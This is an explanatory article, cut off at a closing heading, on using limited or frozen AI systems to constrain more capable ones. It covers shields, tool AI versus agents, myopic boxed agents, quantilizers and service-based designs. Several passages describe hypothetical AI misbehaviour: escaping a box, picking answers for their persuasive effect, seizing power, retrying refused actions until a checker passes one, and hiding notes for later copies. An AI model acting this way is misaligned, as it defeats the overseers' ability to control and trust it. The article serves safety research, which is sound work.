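# Bounded and Non-Adaptive AI Designs as a Means of Constraining More Capable Systems

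## What is withheld from a limited AI system, and how one system checks another

A bounded or non-adaptive AI system is one from which its designers have withheld some ability: to learn after release, to rewrite itself, to take on new goals, or to act without going through a person. Fixed programs are worth building simply because they are easier to test than changing ones, but safety researchers think a limited system could also serve as a *checker*, a program that approves, blocks, overrides or reports what another system does. The *checked system* could be more capable or more adaptive than the checker. Researchers disagree about how far this can go, but it works for small machines that engineers understand well, such as a hot water tank.

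### A fixed program in front of a learning one

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) gave a learning program control of the inflow valve on a simulated 100-litre tank. The program learns by trial and error to use little energy, because the relation between the water level and the energy needed for heating is unknown at the start. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay as it is for at least three seconds after each switch to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off 0 to 1.

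The researchers placed a second program, called a *shield*, between the learner and the valve. They computed it in advance, in under a second, from the rules and a rough model of how the water level can change. The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment makes any move the model allows and the controller responds by opening or closing the valve. An algorithm finds which of the game's 602 positions allow the controller to stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only the actions that lead to those positions.

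To prevent an overflow, the shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the full rate would fill the tank if nobody drew water.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can let the learner choose and replace any unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement works even on a system that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. In a driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still hitting walls at the end of the run, while the shielded one never crashed. In the tank problem, both learners found the best policy, but the shielded one found it sooner. These are toy problems, and the guarantee holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows. If a pipe bursts in the real tank and the model rules that out, for example, the proof no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues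 say the main drawback is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when.

### Four capacities a designer can withhold

The tank's shield does not learn, rewrite itself or pursue any aim beyond its rules, but it can act by moving the valve. Designers can withhold these capacities separately.

A system *learns in use* if its experience after release changes how it behaves. A *frozen* system is one whose program and learned parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay the same while it runs. A frozen chess program can still move pieces on a board. A spam filter may adjust itself with every message its users report, even though it only attaches labels.

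*Self-modification* is a system's changing its own code, parameters or learning procedure. It overlaps with learning, since a learner's parameters change, but the two are distinct. In the tank example, a fixed rule updates the learner's estimates of which action brings reward, and nothing the learner does at the valve can alter that rule. Conversely, a coding assistant with frozen parameters can change its own code if it has write access to its source files. A system can also improve without self-modification. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that pictures advanced AI as a collection of services rather than one agent, describes the usual alternative: developers pool data from many running copies, build an upgraded version centrally, test it and release it. A frozen checker can improve through the same kind of versioned update.

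*Goal extension* occurs when a system adopts aims beyond those it was given, or widens the scope of its existing aims. A delivery robot could learn better routes for years without acquiring any purpose other than delivering parcels. LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. Taking away a system's power to act is not enough to prevent it, because implicit agency can take the form of harmless flattery or deception, and a system that only answers questions is capable of both.

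A system that cannot *act* only computes and displays a result, which people then carry out or ignore. An example is a route planner on a phone, which may well learn from yesterday's traffic.

### Agency as a matter of degree

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, and most systems are agents only in part. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), an overview of LawZero's research, divides agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees.

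*Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning. A classifier trained only to fit its data lacks it, but one that artificially gives a class double weight has it. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning from what the system has stored. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Even the tank's shield is slightly agentic by this measure, with one valve, one fixed preference and hardly any intelligence.

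*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gave the same account a year earlier. It claims that an AI system needs all three parts to pose a danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would deal with most of that danger. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one substantially reduces the risk, which is easier to defend because a system without its own goals can still serve someone else's goals. LawZero's design keeps the intelligence and cuts back the other two parts. It is a predictor, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) specifies that its training takes no account of what its predictions lead to.

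These parts do not match the four capacities exactly. Withholding action reduces affordances. Preventing goal extension fixes the existing goal but does not remove it, so a chess engine that can only aim to win is still goal-directed. Learning in use is grouped with reasoning and stored knowledge under intelligence, which can lead to a mistake about frozen systems.

### Learning is separate from competence

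A system that cannot learn need not be weak. Drexler points out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. In humans, learning quickly and performing well nearly always go together. But suppose a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and people would still call the scientist intelligent.

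AI systems routinely keep their skills after they stop learning. Each released version can be fixed, and an agent that learned from rewards continues to perform after the rewards stop. A program can also download knowledge that people acquire through instruction and study. A frozen system may therefore have any level of skill at release, but it cannot adapt to later changes, including new methods of attack.

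Freezing a system also helps when it is used to check another, because, as Drexler notes, a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another agent's purpose. This rules out collusion that the two systems would have to work out as they interact. However, freezing does not remove a fixed blind spot, which a checked system that finds it can exploit without negotiating.

### Frozen parameters, changing behaviour

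A language model's parameters can stay the same after release, yet its output still depends on its *context*, the text and data it receives along with a question. *ALICE* (2026), a paper on measuring statistical dependence, uses this deliberately. It trains one transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on a whole family of probability distributions. Samples from a distribution that was not in the training then determine which distribution the network represents, with no retraining. The paper also cites a growing body of theoretical and experimental work in which transformers carry out learning procedures while computing a single output.

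A frozen judge can adapt in the same way. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) analyses a transformer that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, given *M* earlier choices by that person. In simplified notation, its prediction is

P(the person prefers the second answer) = σ(μᵀ U φ), where μ = (1/M) Σ zⱼφⱼ

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the pair of answers, φⱼ describes the j-th earlier pair, zⱼ records the person's choice, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training fixes the matrix U. The average μ comes entirely from the context, so the same frozen judge gives different verdicts for different people. This is useful for personalisation but is a weakness in a checker, because whoever supplies the examples can steer the verdict, and sometimes that will be the system being checked.

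*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how the preferences of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, over 50 outcomes varied between deployment settings. With the model's step-by-step reasoning on, 29 outcomes moved by five or more ranks, although the rankings as a whole stayed similar (a mean rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). With reasoning off, 20 outcomes moved that far. In that run, rankings of money and world events did not change between settings, while the lowest correlation was 0.80 for self-preservation and 0.68 for animal welfare. These are elicited preferences from one model, so they provide little direct evidence about a checker's decisions. They do suggest that a test in one setting is weak evidence about another, even when the model's parameters have not changed.

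Memory and surrounding software widen the effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could turn a predictor without goals into an agent. A program repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carries out the answer, and feeds back the result. None of this changes the predictor's parameters, so freezing a language model's parameters is not enough to make it non-adaptive in use. The designer also has to clear or fix the context between decisions, block access to stored memory, and prevent changes to the software that connects the model to the world. The tank's shield also carries information from one second to the next, such as how long ago the valve moved, but its designers could list every state it can be in.

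Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, distinguishes two kinds of agentic system, each understood as this whole arrangement of model, memory and tools. A *bounded agentic system* may plan, delegate and act, but its designers fix in advance what it can see, which tools it can use, what effects it can have and when it must stop. Its components keep their roles, so one that fills in passport forms cannot start calling new tools or directing other components. A *governable adaptive agentic system* has explicit rules that set the limits of legitimate behaviour, rather than a fixed list. Within those limits, a component may take on a new role, provided that the delegation is open and does not silently widen permissions.

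A checker can compare each of a bounded system's actions with a list, but for an adaptive system it has to decide whether each new role or permission falls within the rules, which may require interpretation. Alglave's column is a proposal and includes no tests. She thinks even bounded systems are hard to control today, because language models can fail to follow their instructions and do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. She proposes adding controls that the surrounding system enforces regardless of the model's output.

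### Blocking, taking over and raising an alarm

The most direct way to constrain a system is to approve or block each action before it takes effect. Every relevant action must pass through the checker, and the checker must decide quickly enough for the work to continue. The checker needs no insight into the system it checks. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shielding, describes shields as treating an existing policy as a black box and intervening only where its behaviour would break the specification, the explicit statement of what counts as safe.

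Blocking an action does not help when doing nothing is dangerous, as in a moving car. The checker then has to take control, for one action or until the danger has passed, so it needs a safe action of its own. The tank's shield takes control in this way on a small scale when it replaces the learner's choice. A checker that raises an alarm only has to detect trouble, but whoever receives the alarm has to be present, believe it and respond before the harm is done.

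All of these arrangements can make the same two errors. A *missed harm* is a harmful action that the checker passes, and a *false alarm* is a harmless one that it stops or reports. If a checker estimates the probability of harm and blocks actions above some threshold, lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. The shield at the tank produces false alarms by design. Opening the valve at 95 litres would usually be harmless, since somebody may be drawing water, but the shield forbids it because the tank could overflow. The shield never allows an overflow as long as the model of the tank is accurate.

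Few checkers can rely on a model that good, and when harm is rare, even low error rates produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a checker misses 1% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the checker catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. A person investigating the alarms would therefore find about 100 false ones for each real harm. To reduce that to one false alarm per harm caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

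The effect of false positives depends on what the checker does when it flags something. If it blocks the work, 1% of harmless work stops, which may be tolerable. If it takes over, control passes to what may be a cruder controller nearly ten thousand times. If it raises alarms, people will probably stop reading them.

The 1% miss rate also holds only for actions like those in the test. If a checked system tries again after each refusal, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, it has an even chance of getting at least one action through in 69 attempts. A frozen checker with no randomness and no memory gives the same result for the same action every time. Repeating a refused action therefore doesn't help the checked system, but a variant that passes once will keep passing until somebody replaces the checker.

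### Safe in itself, and strong enough

Whether a checker is safe and whether it is strong enough to constrain the system it checks are separate questions. A safe checker could not acquire goals nobody gave it, serve a malicious user, or become an agent through the software around it. Whether it is strong enough depends on the *capability gap*, which is how far the other system exceeds it on the matter being checked. For example, a program that approves everything is harmless in itself but constrains nothing, and a very capable model might spot every dangerous plan but be dangerous itself.

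The tank's shield does well on both counts, and it does not need to match the learner's intelligence. Its guarantee covers every possible sequence of valve movements, so even a far cleverer learner could not use the valve to overflow the tank. However, the guarantee covers only the valve, so it would offer little protection if the learner could also send emails.

For wider tasks, even researchers within one programme give answers that seem to conflict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. Fornasiere and colleagues draw on a tradition in the theory of proofs in which a limited but trustworthy verifier benefits from the advice of a powerful, untrusted prover. Both can be right if checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. That holds for a water level and for a formal proof, but it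 is much less clear whether it holds for a long computer program or for a plan whose harm would appear only months later.

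## Arguments over tool AI, oracles and agents with bounded tasks

A checker is of little use if it is dangerous itself. People were arguing about whether limited AI systems would be safe long before there were capable language models. Much of the argument goes back to Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell did not recommend the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to make sure that the first superintelligent AI would have goals in harmony with human ones. One objection from Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, was that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He thought a *tool AI* would be much safer. LessWrong, the forum where he posted the critique, credits him with coining the term.

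### Compute the best action, then display it

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI is Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings to see another, and a person still has to do the driving.

Karnofsky split such a program into two steps. The program first calculates which action would maximise a chosen measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well. An agent instead carries out the best action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all software, and so could choose which second step to write. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well list its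 top answers with a score for each.

Neither step instructs a tool to maximise anything in the world. The tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately. He contrasted tools with the usual picture of an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. He complained that a paper on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom assumed an agent with its own goals, confined in a box. Such an agent might use its answers to escape, whereas a route planner has no goals that escaping would serve.

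Karnofsky also argued that a team releasing a superintelligent agent to reshape the world could not test it first. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the team's argument that the agent's goals were safe. Users of a tool, by contrast, can read its proposal, change the measure it optimizes if the proposal looks destructive, and run it again.

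Karnofsky expected some to object that gathering data is already a form of action, which would make a tool an agent. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend gathering more, and that people can automate particular kinds of data collection that have proved safe. Others thought advanced AI would have to rewrite itself. Karnofsky doubted this, but said that even then a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement, stop, and yield a new tool.

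### What the two steps leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the design is simple only when described in English. Karnofsky had once sketched it as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes by what the user wants, and reports the best action. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) listed four components of the sketch whose workings nobody had explained: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding good plans without trying all of them, and explaining the result.

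Even Google Maps does not try every route. Standard search methods take shortcuts, and some of the faster ones guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best. The shortcuts matter more on harder problems. For instance, it is easy to compute what any sequence of moves does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that improved on results like these would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, which would make the "calculation" in Karnofsky's first step a research project.

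Explaining the result is no easier. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people cannot work out for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. (Other programs can now predict folding, but that mostly means trusting a second program.)

Designers could add understandability to the score, but Yudkowsky thought this would cause new trouble. In an example he adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is unavoidable and close, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost and the prediction has come true, although the tool only displayed an answer.

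Karnofsky responded with a more precise proposal. He imagined that somebody had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy without carrying it out. A fixed procedure with no goal of its own would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry it out by other means.

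Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's models of the world need not contain anything a person would recognise, because they only have to predict the next input. A user could have AIXI maximise some feature of those inputs, but not a feature of the outside world. A readable list of a plan's effects must also omit most of them. For example, one plan for getting a user's grandmother out of a burning house might destroy her music collection. A program with no information that the collection matters may leave it off the list, and listing every effect would take forever.

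Karnofsky granted that these problems were hard, but observed that ordinary software handles similar ones. His example was Google Maps, which does not "think" like a person but displays a map that makes its predictions understandable. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far less complex than a human brain. He pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a film recommendation contest, blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations. By this stage, their disagreement rested on intuitions about which existing software a superintelligent tool would resemble.

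By 2016 Karnofsky still saw potential in tool AI, but thought it more likely than before that the approach would prove infeasible. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* explains why. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, seemed to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning also made it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results.

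Language models fit neither man's expectations very well. They have broad skills and by default only display text, much as Karnofsky imagined. But their developers cannot find the reasons for an answer just by reading the parameters, and the software around a model can make it an agent.

### Answers chosen for their effect on the reader

In *Tools versus agents*, also a reply to Karnofsky, Armstrong assumes that the tool is superintelligent and considers what plans it would list. He argues that if people asked it how to prevent human suffering, it would offer a very long list, mostly of ways to kill or lobotomise everybody, and the good plans might not appear at all. Armstrong thought even this would be valuable, because people could correct the measure and try again, provided they understood the options.

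The plans would not come with headings that accurately described them, however. A real plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a series of commands. People would have to rely on the tool's summary, so defining a good summary would involve nearly all of the difficulty that Karnofsky had hoped to avoid. If the rule is that people in the future would agree with the summary, a plan that rewires their minds to make them agree scores very well. People also cannot choose a rule by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the samples summarize. They could train the tool on toy problems and spot-check the results, which Armstrong considered better than nothing but weak as a security measure.

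Armstrong found one advantage of a tool over an agent. If a plan begins by killing one person and then another, people will stop it early, so it would fail and the tool would not propose it. But this also favours plans that people will not want to stop until it is too late. Many efficient plans would make use of the superintelligent tool itself, for example by having people consult it constantly or build an agent from it. Armstrong concluded that a tool is slightly safer than a free agent, but that oracles were more sensible to study.

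Much of this depends on what the tool scores. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, one reader pointed out that Karnofsky's sketch doesn't specify whether the program predicts what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if it displays that action. Suppose that plan X would save 1,000 lives, but people would accept it only 10% of the time, while plan Y would save 500 and people would accept it 90% of the time. A tool that scores plans as if people had carried them out ranks X first, 1,000 to 500, while one that scores the effect of displaying them ranks Y first, 450 to 100. Under the second rule, any wording that makes people more likely to accept a plan raises its score, even if the wording is inaccurate.

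Karnofsky's tool follows the first rule, and Armstrong's worst cases arise only under the second. A designer might still drift from the first to the second, because a tool that recommends plans nobody will accept is annoying. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings of its answers have already moved partway, because they are selecting answers by how readers react. LawZero tries to keep to the first rule by training its predictor without regard to what its predictions lead to.

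The system might also perform internal optimisation that nobody wrote into its final step. Karnofsky quotes an older argument of Yudkowsky's that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and pick an answer from an enormous space of possibilities. Karnofsky found this vague, and it does not show that a system which searches hard for an answer also has goals for what happens after it answers. Armstrong makes the more modest claim that a superintelligent AI might need goals at some point in its development. Its builders would then have to be sure that they had removed them, because an AI that kept its goals would be an agent that uses people to carry out its plans.

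### Which tools the objections reach

Some of these objections apply to all tools, even simple ones. A route planner can misinterpret a request or omit something important, such as a steep hill on a wheelchair user's route. Anyone can connect a tool's output to a machine that acts on it. Consulting people on decisions also takes time. Yudkowsky gave the example of a car that adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and most software also acts without asking its user. These objections are reasons to design tools carefully and to control what people connect to them, but they are not evidence that a tool will work against its user.

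Persuasion does not require superintelligence. A news feed that ranks headlines by clicks is a tool by Karnofsky's definition because it only displays information, yet it selects headlines for their effect on readers. The problem comes from scoring headlines by clicks, and it gets worse as the system becomes more skilled, since a system that can predict its readers accurately has more ways to influence them.

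The objection that people cannot evaluate the plans applies mostly to tools far beyond human understanding, and even then only where mistakes do serious harm. Nobody needs to follow the search behind a driving route, because a bad route wastes a few minutes and people notice. A chess program's move is mysterious but harmless. But if a tool plans the release of an engineered organism, and people can neither follow the reasoning nor try the plan on a small scale, they have only the tool's own assessment to rely on. A tool would also be most useful in this situation, since people can manage without advice they could have worked out themselves.

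Karnofsky's argument is therefore convincing for limited subjects and for results that people can test, but weaker for the superintelligent planner he hoped would make research on safe agents unnecessary.

### Known algorithms and no self-improvement

Yudkowsky had limited designs of his own in mind, including some that can act. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website that carried much of his writing on AI, describes a powerful AI that runs algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its power might come from its computing resources. For example, a company could run something like deep learning on a huge cluster to produce a system capable of designing new kinds of molecular machinery, while staff continuously monitored its processes and every problem it was working on.

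Because the algorithms stay the same, whatever the staff learn about the system stays true. They also don't have to prove that its goals will survive a rewrite. But the system lacks any capability that self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that is. Arbital gives this uncertainty as one reason MIRI did not restrict its work to such designs.

An AI that cannot change its own code might instead build a separate program with the changes it would have made to itself, much as people who could not rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster built calculators. A ban on self-modification has to cover what the system can build and run elsewhere, or the system must have no incentive to get around the ban. Constant supervision could catch most attempts, but it might miss some.

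In the discussion under the page, a commenter doubted that self-modification deserves a separate category. The commenter argued that AI systems already help people design AI systems and will do more of it, and that if an AI starts building successors nobody asked for, control has already failed. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would probably help far more with making AI capable than with making it controllable. He cited Eurisko, an early program that achieved some self-improvement while its author, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control. He thought the category matters if some organisation can reach advanced AI while people still understand the algorithms and can monitor what the system is thinking.

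A frozen language model meets only half of this description. It does not improve itself, and its developers know the algorithm that trained it. They know much less about the algorithm that the trained parameters carry out, and a monitor would need to understand that algorithm.

### Orders with an end

Another way to limit an agent is to give it bounded tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability) that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. The alternative, which Bostrom calls a *sovereign*, is an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement.

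Arbital gives several reasons why a task-directed AI might be easier to make safe. It can ask its user questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for the task at hand. Its designers also have less to specify, since "cure cancer without killing the patients" is hard to define but probably easier to define than everything people value. The page describes the improvement as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The design also creates a lasting danger, because whoever controls such a powerful and obedient AI may abuse it.

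A bounded task limits an AI only if more effort eventually stops improving its score. Suppose an AI's task is to paint one car pink, and its score is the probability that the car is pink. Although the task sounds bounded, the AI can always raise its score a little by adding another coat, guarding the car, or removing anyone who might repaint it. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a similar example, an AI that should paint all cars pink without filling the rest of the reachable universe with pink cars. Unsolved problems include how to measure side effects, when to ask the user, and how to get an AI to stop trying so hard.

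Asking the user may also be too slow, as Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the Arbital page. If every medium-term decision needs a person, and deciding well means consulting other AI systems that need people in turn, the human effort can grow exponentially. He proposed an AI that predicts what its user would say and asks only occasionally. He argued that it would fail catastrophically only if its predictions were wrong or if an AI that always asks would have failed too. Yudkowsky thought it might be much easier to build an AI that avoids unnecessary effects and reports large ones than one that can predict what people want. They disagreed about how bad the prediction errors would be. Christiano expected them to be regrettable but mostly harmless, while Yudkowsky feared that a strong optimiser would seek out the proposals a person would approve by mistake.

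### An agent whose horizon ends at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a *boxed myopic* agent, which maximizes reward only over a limited period. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints a limited amount of text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

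An episode has *m* steps, numbered from 0. At step *j* of an episode, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

V = E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁]

where E means the expected value and each r is the reward at one step. Nothing after the last step counts. While the door is closed, the agent cannot affect the outside world, and once the door opens, the operator has already given all the rewards for the episode. Taking over a bank, or a country, would therefore do nothing for V. Most arguments that an advanced agent would seek power assume that power helps it reach its goal, and here it does not.

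In other respects, the design is very capable and adaptive. The agent keeps probabilities for a vast number of possible models of the world, updates them after every observation, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of such an episode is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so it calls on the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They suspect it would do far better, for instance by proposing cancer research that no human had thought of.

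The proof assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. The agent would therefore have to simulate the entire world alongside countless alternatives, which is why the paper calls the algorithm not "remotely tractable". The proof also establishes safety only in the limit, after a great deal of learning. Early on, the agent might wrongly believe that outside events determine its current reward, which would give it a reason to influence them.

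Even a perfect version of the design would give the agent an incentive to please the operator. If the agent can earn a reward of 1 with either a correct proof or a false one that the operator will not see through, ending the episode when the operator leaves gives it no reason to prefer the correct proof. Nor does it make the agent's advice safe to follow outside. The design removes a motive for seizing power, which is a large part of the worry about superintelligent agents, but it does not solve the problem of judging the answers, which Yudkowsky and Armstrong had identified. Researchers have since tried training real language models with short horizons.

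### Choosing well without choosing the best

An agent can also be safer if it does not look for the best action. A page on the AI Alignment Forum describes such *mild optimisation* as a very general kind of limitation. The best-known formal version is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI.

A quantilizer needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as one based on records of what competent people do in the same situation. The designer also supplies a score for how useful each action seems, and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability. With q = 1% and a distribution based on human behavior, it acts as a person would in the best 1% of cases, as measured by the score.

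The score may be badly wrong, so suppose that each action also has a true cost c(a), never negative, that nobody knows how to write down. The kept actions together had probability q, and the quantilizer scales them up so that they add up to 1. This multiplies the probability of each by 1/q, while every other action gets probability 0. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action a, it follows that Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q, and therefore

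expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under p)

If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.000001 and q is 1%, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the trusted distribution carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, and the quantilizer carries a risk of at most one in ten thousand. The quantilizer's risk is that high only if every catastrophic action is in the top 1% by score. An ordinary maximiser has no such bound, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is catastrophic and very rare in the trusted distribution.

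No rule that guarantees at most a hundredfold increase in expected harm, whichever actions turn out to be harmful, can achieve a higher expected score than a 1% quantilizer. To keep that guarantee, a rule can't make any action more than a hundred times as probable as it was under the base distribution, because that action might be the only harmful one. Within this limit, the expected score is highest when the top-scoring actions get the full hundredfold increase until the probabilities add up to 1, as they do in a 1% quantilizer.

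The same inequality also limits the benefits, because it applies whether or not c is something bad. The quantilizer can match what people achieve on a very good day, but it cannot reliably do what they almost never do. If competent people would find a cure for a disease with probability one in a million, the quantilizer finds it with probability at most one in ten thousand.

Everything else depends on the trusted distribution, whose expected harm must be low even when very rare actions are included. This is hard to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million actions would take about three million independent samples without a single case. If the quantilizer draws from a model that imitates people, the bound applies to the harm from the model's output, including its mistakes, rather than the harm from what people actually do.

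An action must also do the same amount of harm whoever takes it. Buying a particular share does little harm when one trader in a thousand does it, but it could do a lot if every copy of a popular program bought that share on the same morning.

The bound weakens quickly over long tasks if the quantilizer chooses each step separately, because the factors multiply. At q = 1%, three steps allow a factor of 100 × 100 × 100, or one million. The bound on expected harm then rises from 0.000001 to 1, which gives no reassurance. Treating the whole plan as a single action restores the factor of 100, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

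### Services that stop when the work is done

In Drexler's services model, each AI service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, receives a text, uses limited computing to translate it, returns the translation and stops. Other services could design circuits, test software or help build better services. People, and programs they direct, would select which services to run.

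In 2015, before he published that model, Drexler suggested ways to use even very powerful learners whose motives nobody understands. One was to limit what they know. Developers would first compress a learner to as little content as possible. A learner that fits into a hundred kilobytes may be very good at learning, but it has no room for an encyclopaedia. The developers would then teach it only what a task requires, such as chemistry but nothing about human psychology.

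He also proposed restarting the system from checkpoints. Developers save a copy of the system before a task, let it learn during the task, take the answer, and restore the saved copy. The restored copy keeps nothing from the task, so the system cannot build up experience of its users or use its own memory to pursue a plan over many sessions. Developers can also run the same copy many times and compare the results.

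The weak point in both methods is defining what counts as information. A small amount of knowledge can be dangerous, since a password is only a few bytes long, and a clever learner might infer a lot about people from data that seems unrelated to them. A restarted system could also leave notes for later copies in its answers, if those answers come back to it as data. Developers would have to control the system's outputs as carefully as its memory.

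A more general objection is that users can combine bounded services into an unbounded agent. If one service plans, another writes code and a third runs it, each for no more than an hour, a program that passes results between them in a loop can keep going for years. Every component respects its limits, but the whole system has a persistent goal and can act on it. Drexler accepts that people could build such agents but disputes that they need to, since services could do the same work while people choose among competing proposals. His model therefore shows that highly capable AI does not have to be a single agent with open-ended goals, but not that nobody will build one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools.

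### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build powerful AI tools that lack at least one of three properties: *autonomy* (independence of action), *generality* (breadth of scope and adaptability) and *intelligence* (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines full AGI as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He prefers this to defining AGI as "human-level AI", which he thinks is a poor definition because it leaves open which humans and which abilities, and because existing systems already exceed people at some things.

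The proposal still permits many kinds of systems. A program that predicts protein structures may be far better at it than any scientist, because it does nothing else. A driverless car may act on its own, but only on roads. A very capable general adviser is acceptable as long as people make the decisions. Unlike a ban on agents, the proposal also permits the tank's shield, which acts without human approval but whose knowledge is limited to a valve.

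Aguirre's scheme resembles the account in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also published in 2025, which names three ingredients and recommends leaving one out. But the ingredients differ. Affordances and goal-directedness both belong under Aguirre's autonomy, and LawZero's account does not treat generality separately. Aguirre's scheme would therefore permit a narrow agent with strong goals, while LawZero would ask how much harm the agent could do within its subject, since even a program that only designs viruses could be dangerous.

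Fornasiere and colleagues expect that leaving out one ingredient would reduce the risk but not remove it, and the same is probably true of Aguirre's scheme. Each of the three properties is also a matter of degree, so any rule based on them needs thresholds. Somebody also has to measure autonomy in a system whose behaviour depends on the software around it.

Some of these properties are also harder to withhold than others. A developer cannot easily remove generality from a language model trained on text about every subject, and has little commercial reason to withhold the intelligence that customers pay for. Autonomy is easier to leave out, but a customer can restore it with a short program unless the developer also controls how people use the model.

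## Proposals for a limited AI that guards against all others

A developer who leaves autonomy or generality out of a model cannot stop other developers from including them in theirs. Some researchers have therefore proposed a limited AI that would monitor everyone and stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. This is the most ambitious job for a checker, because the checker would have to constrain every AI project in the world, including future ones.

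### Goertzel's AI Nanny

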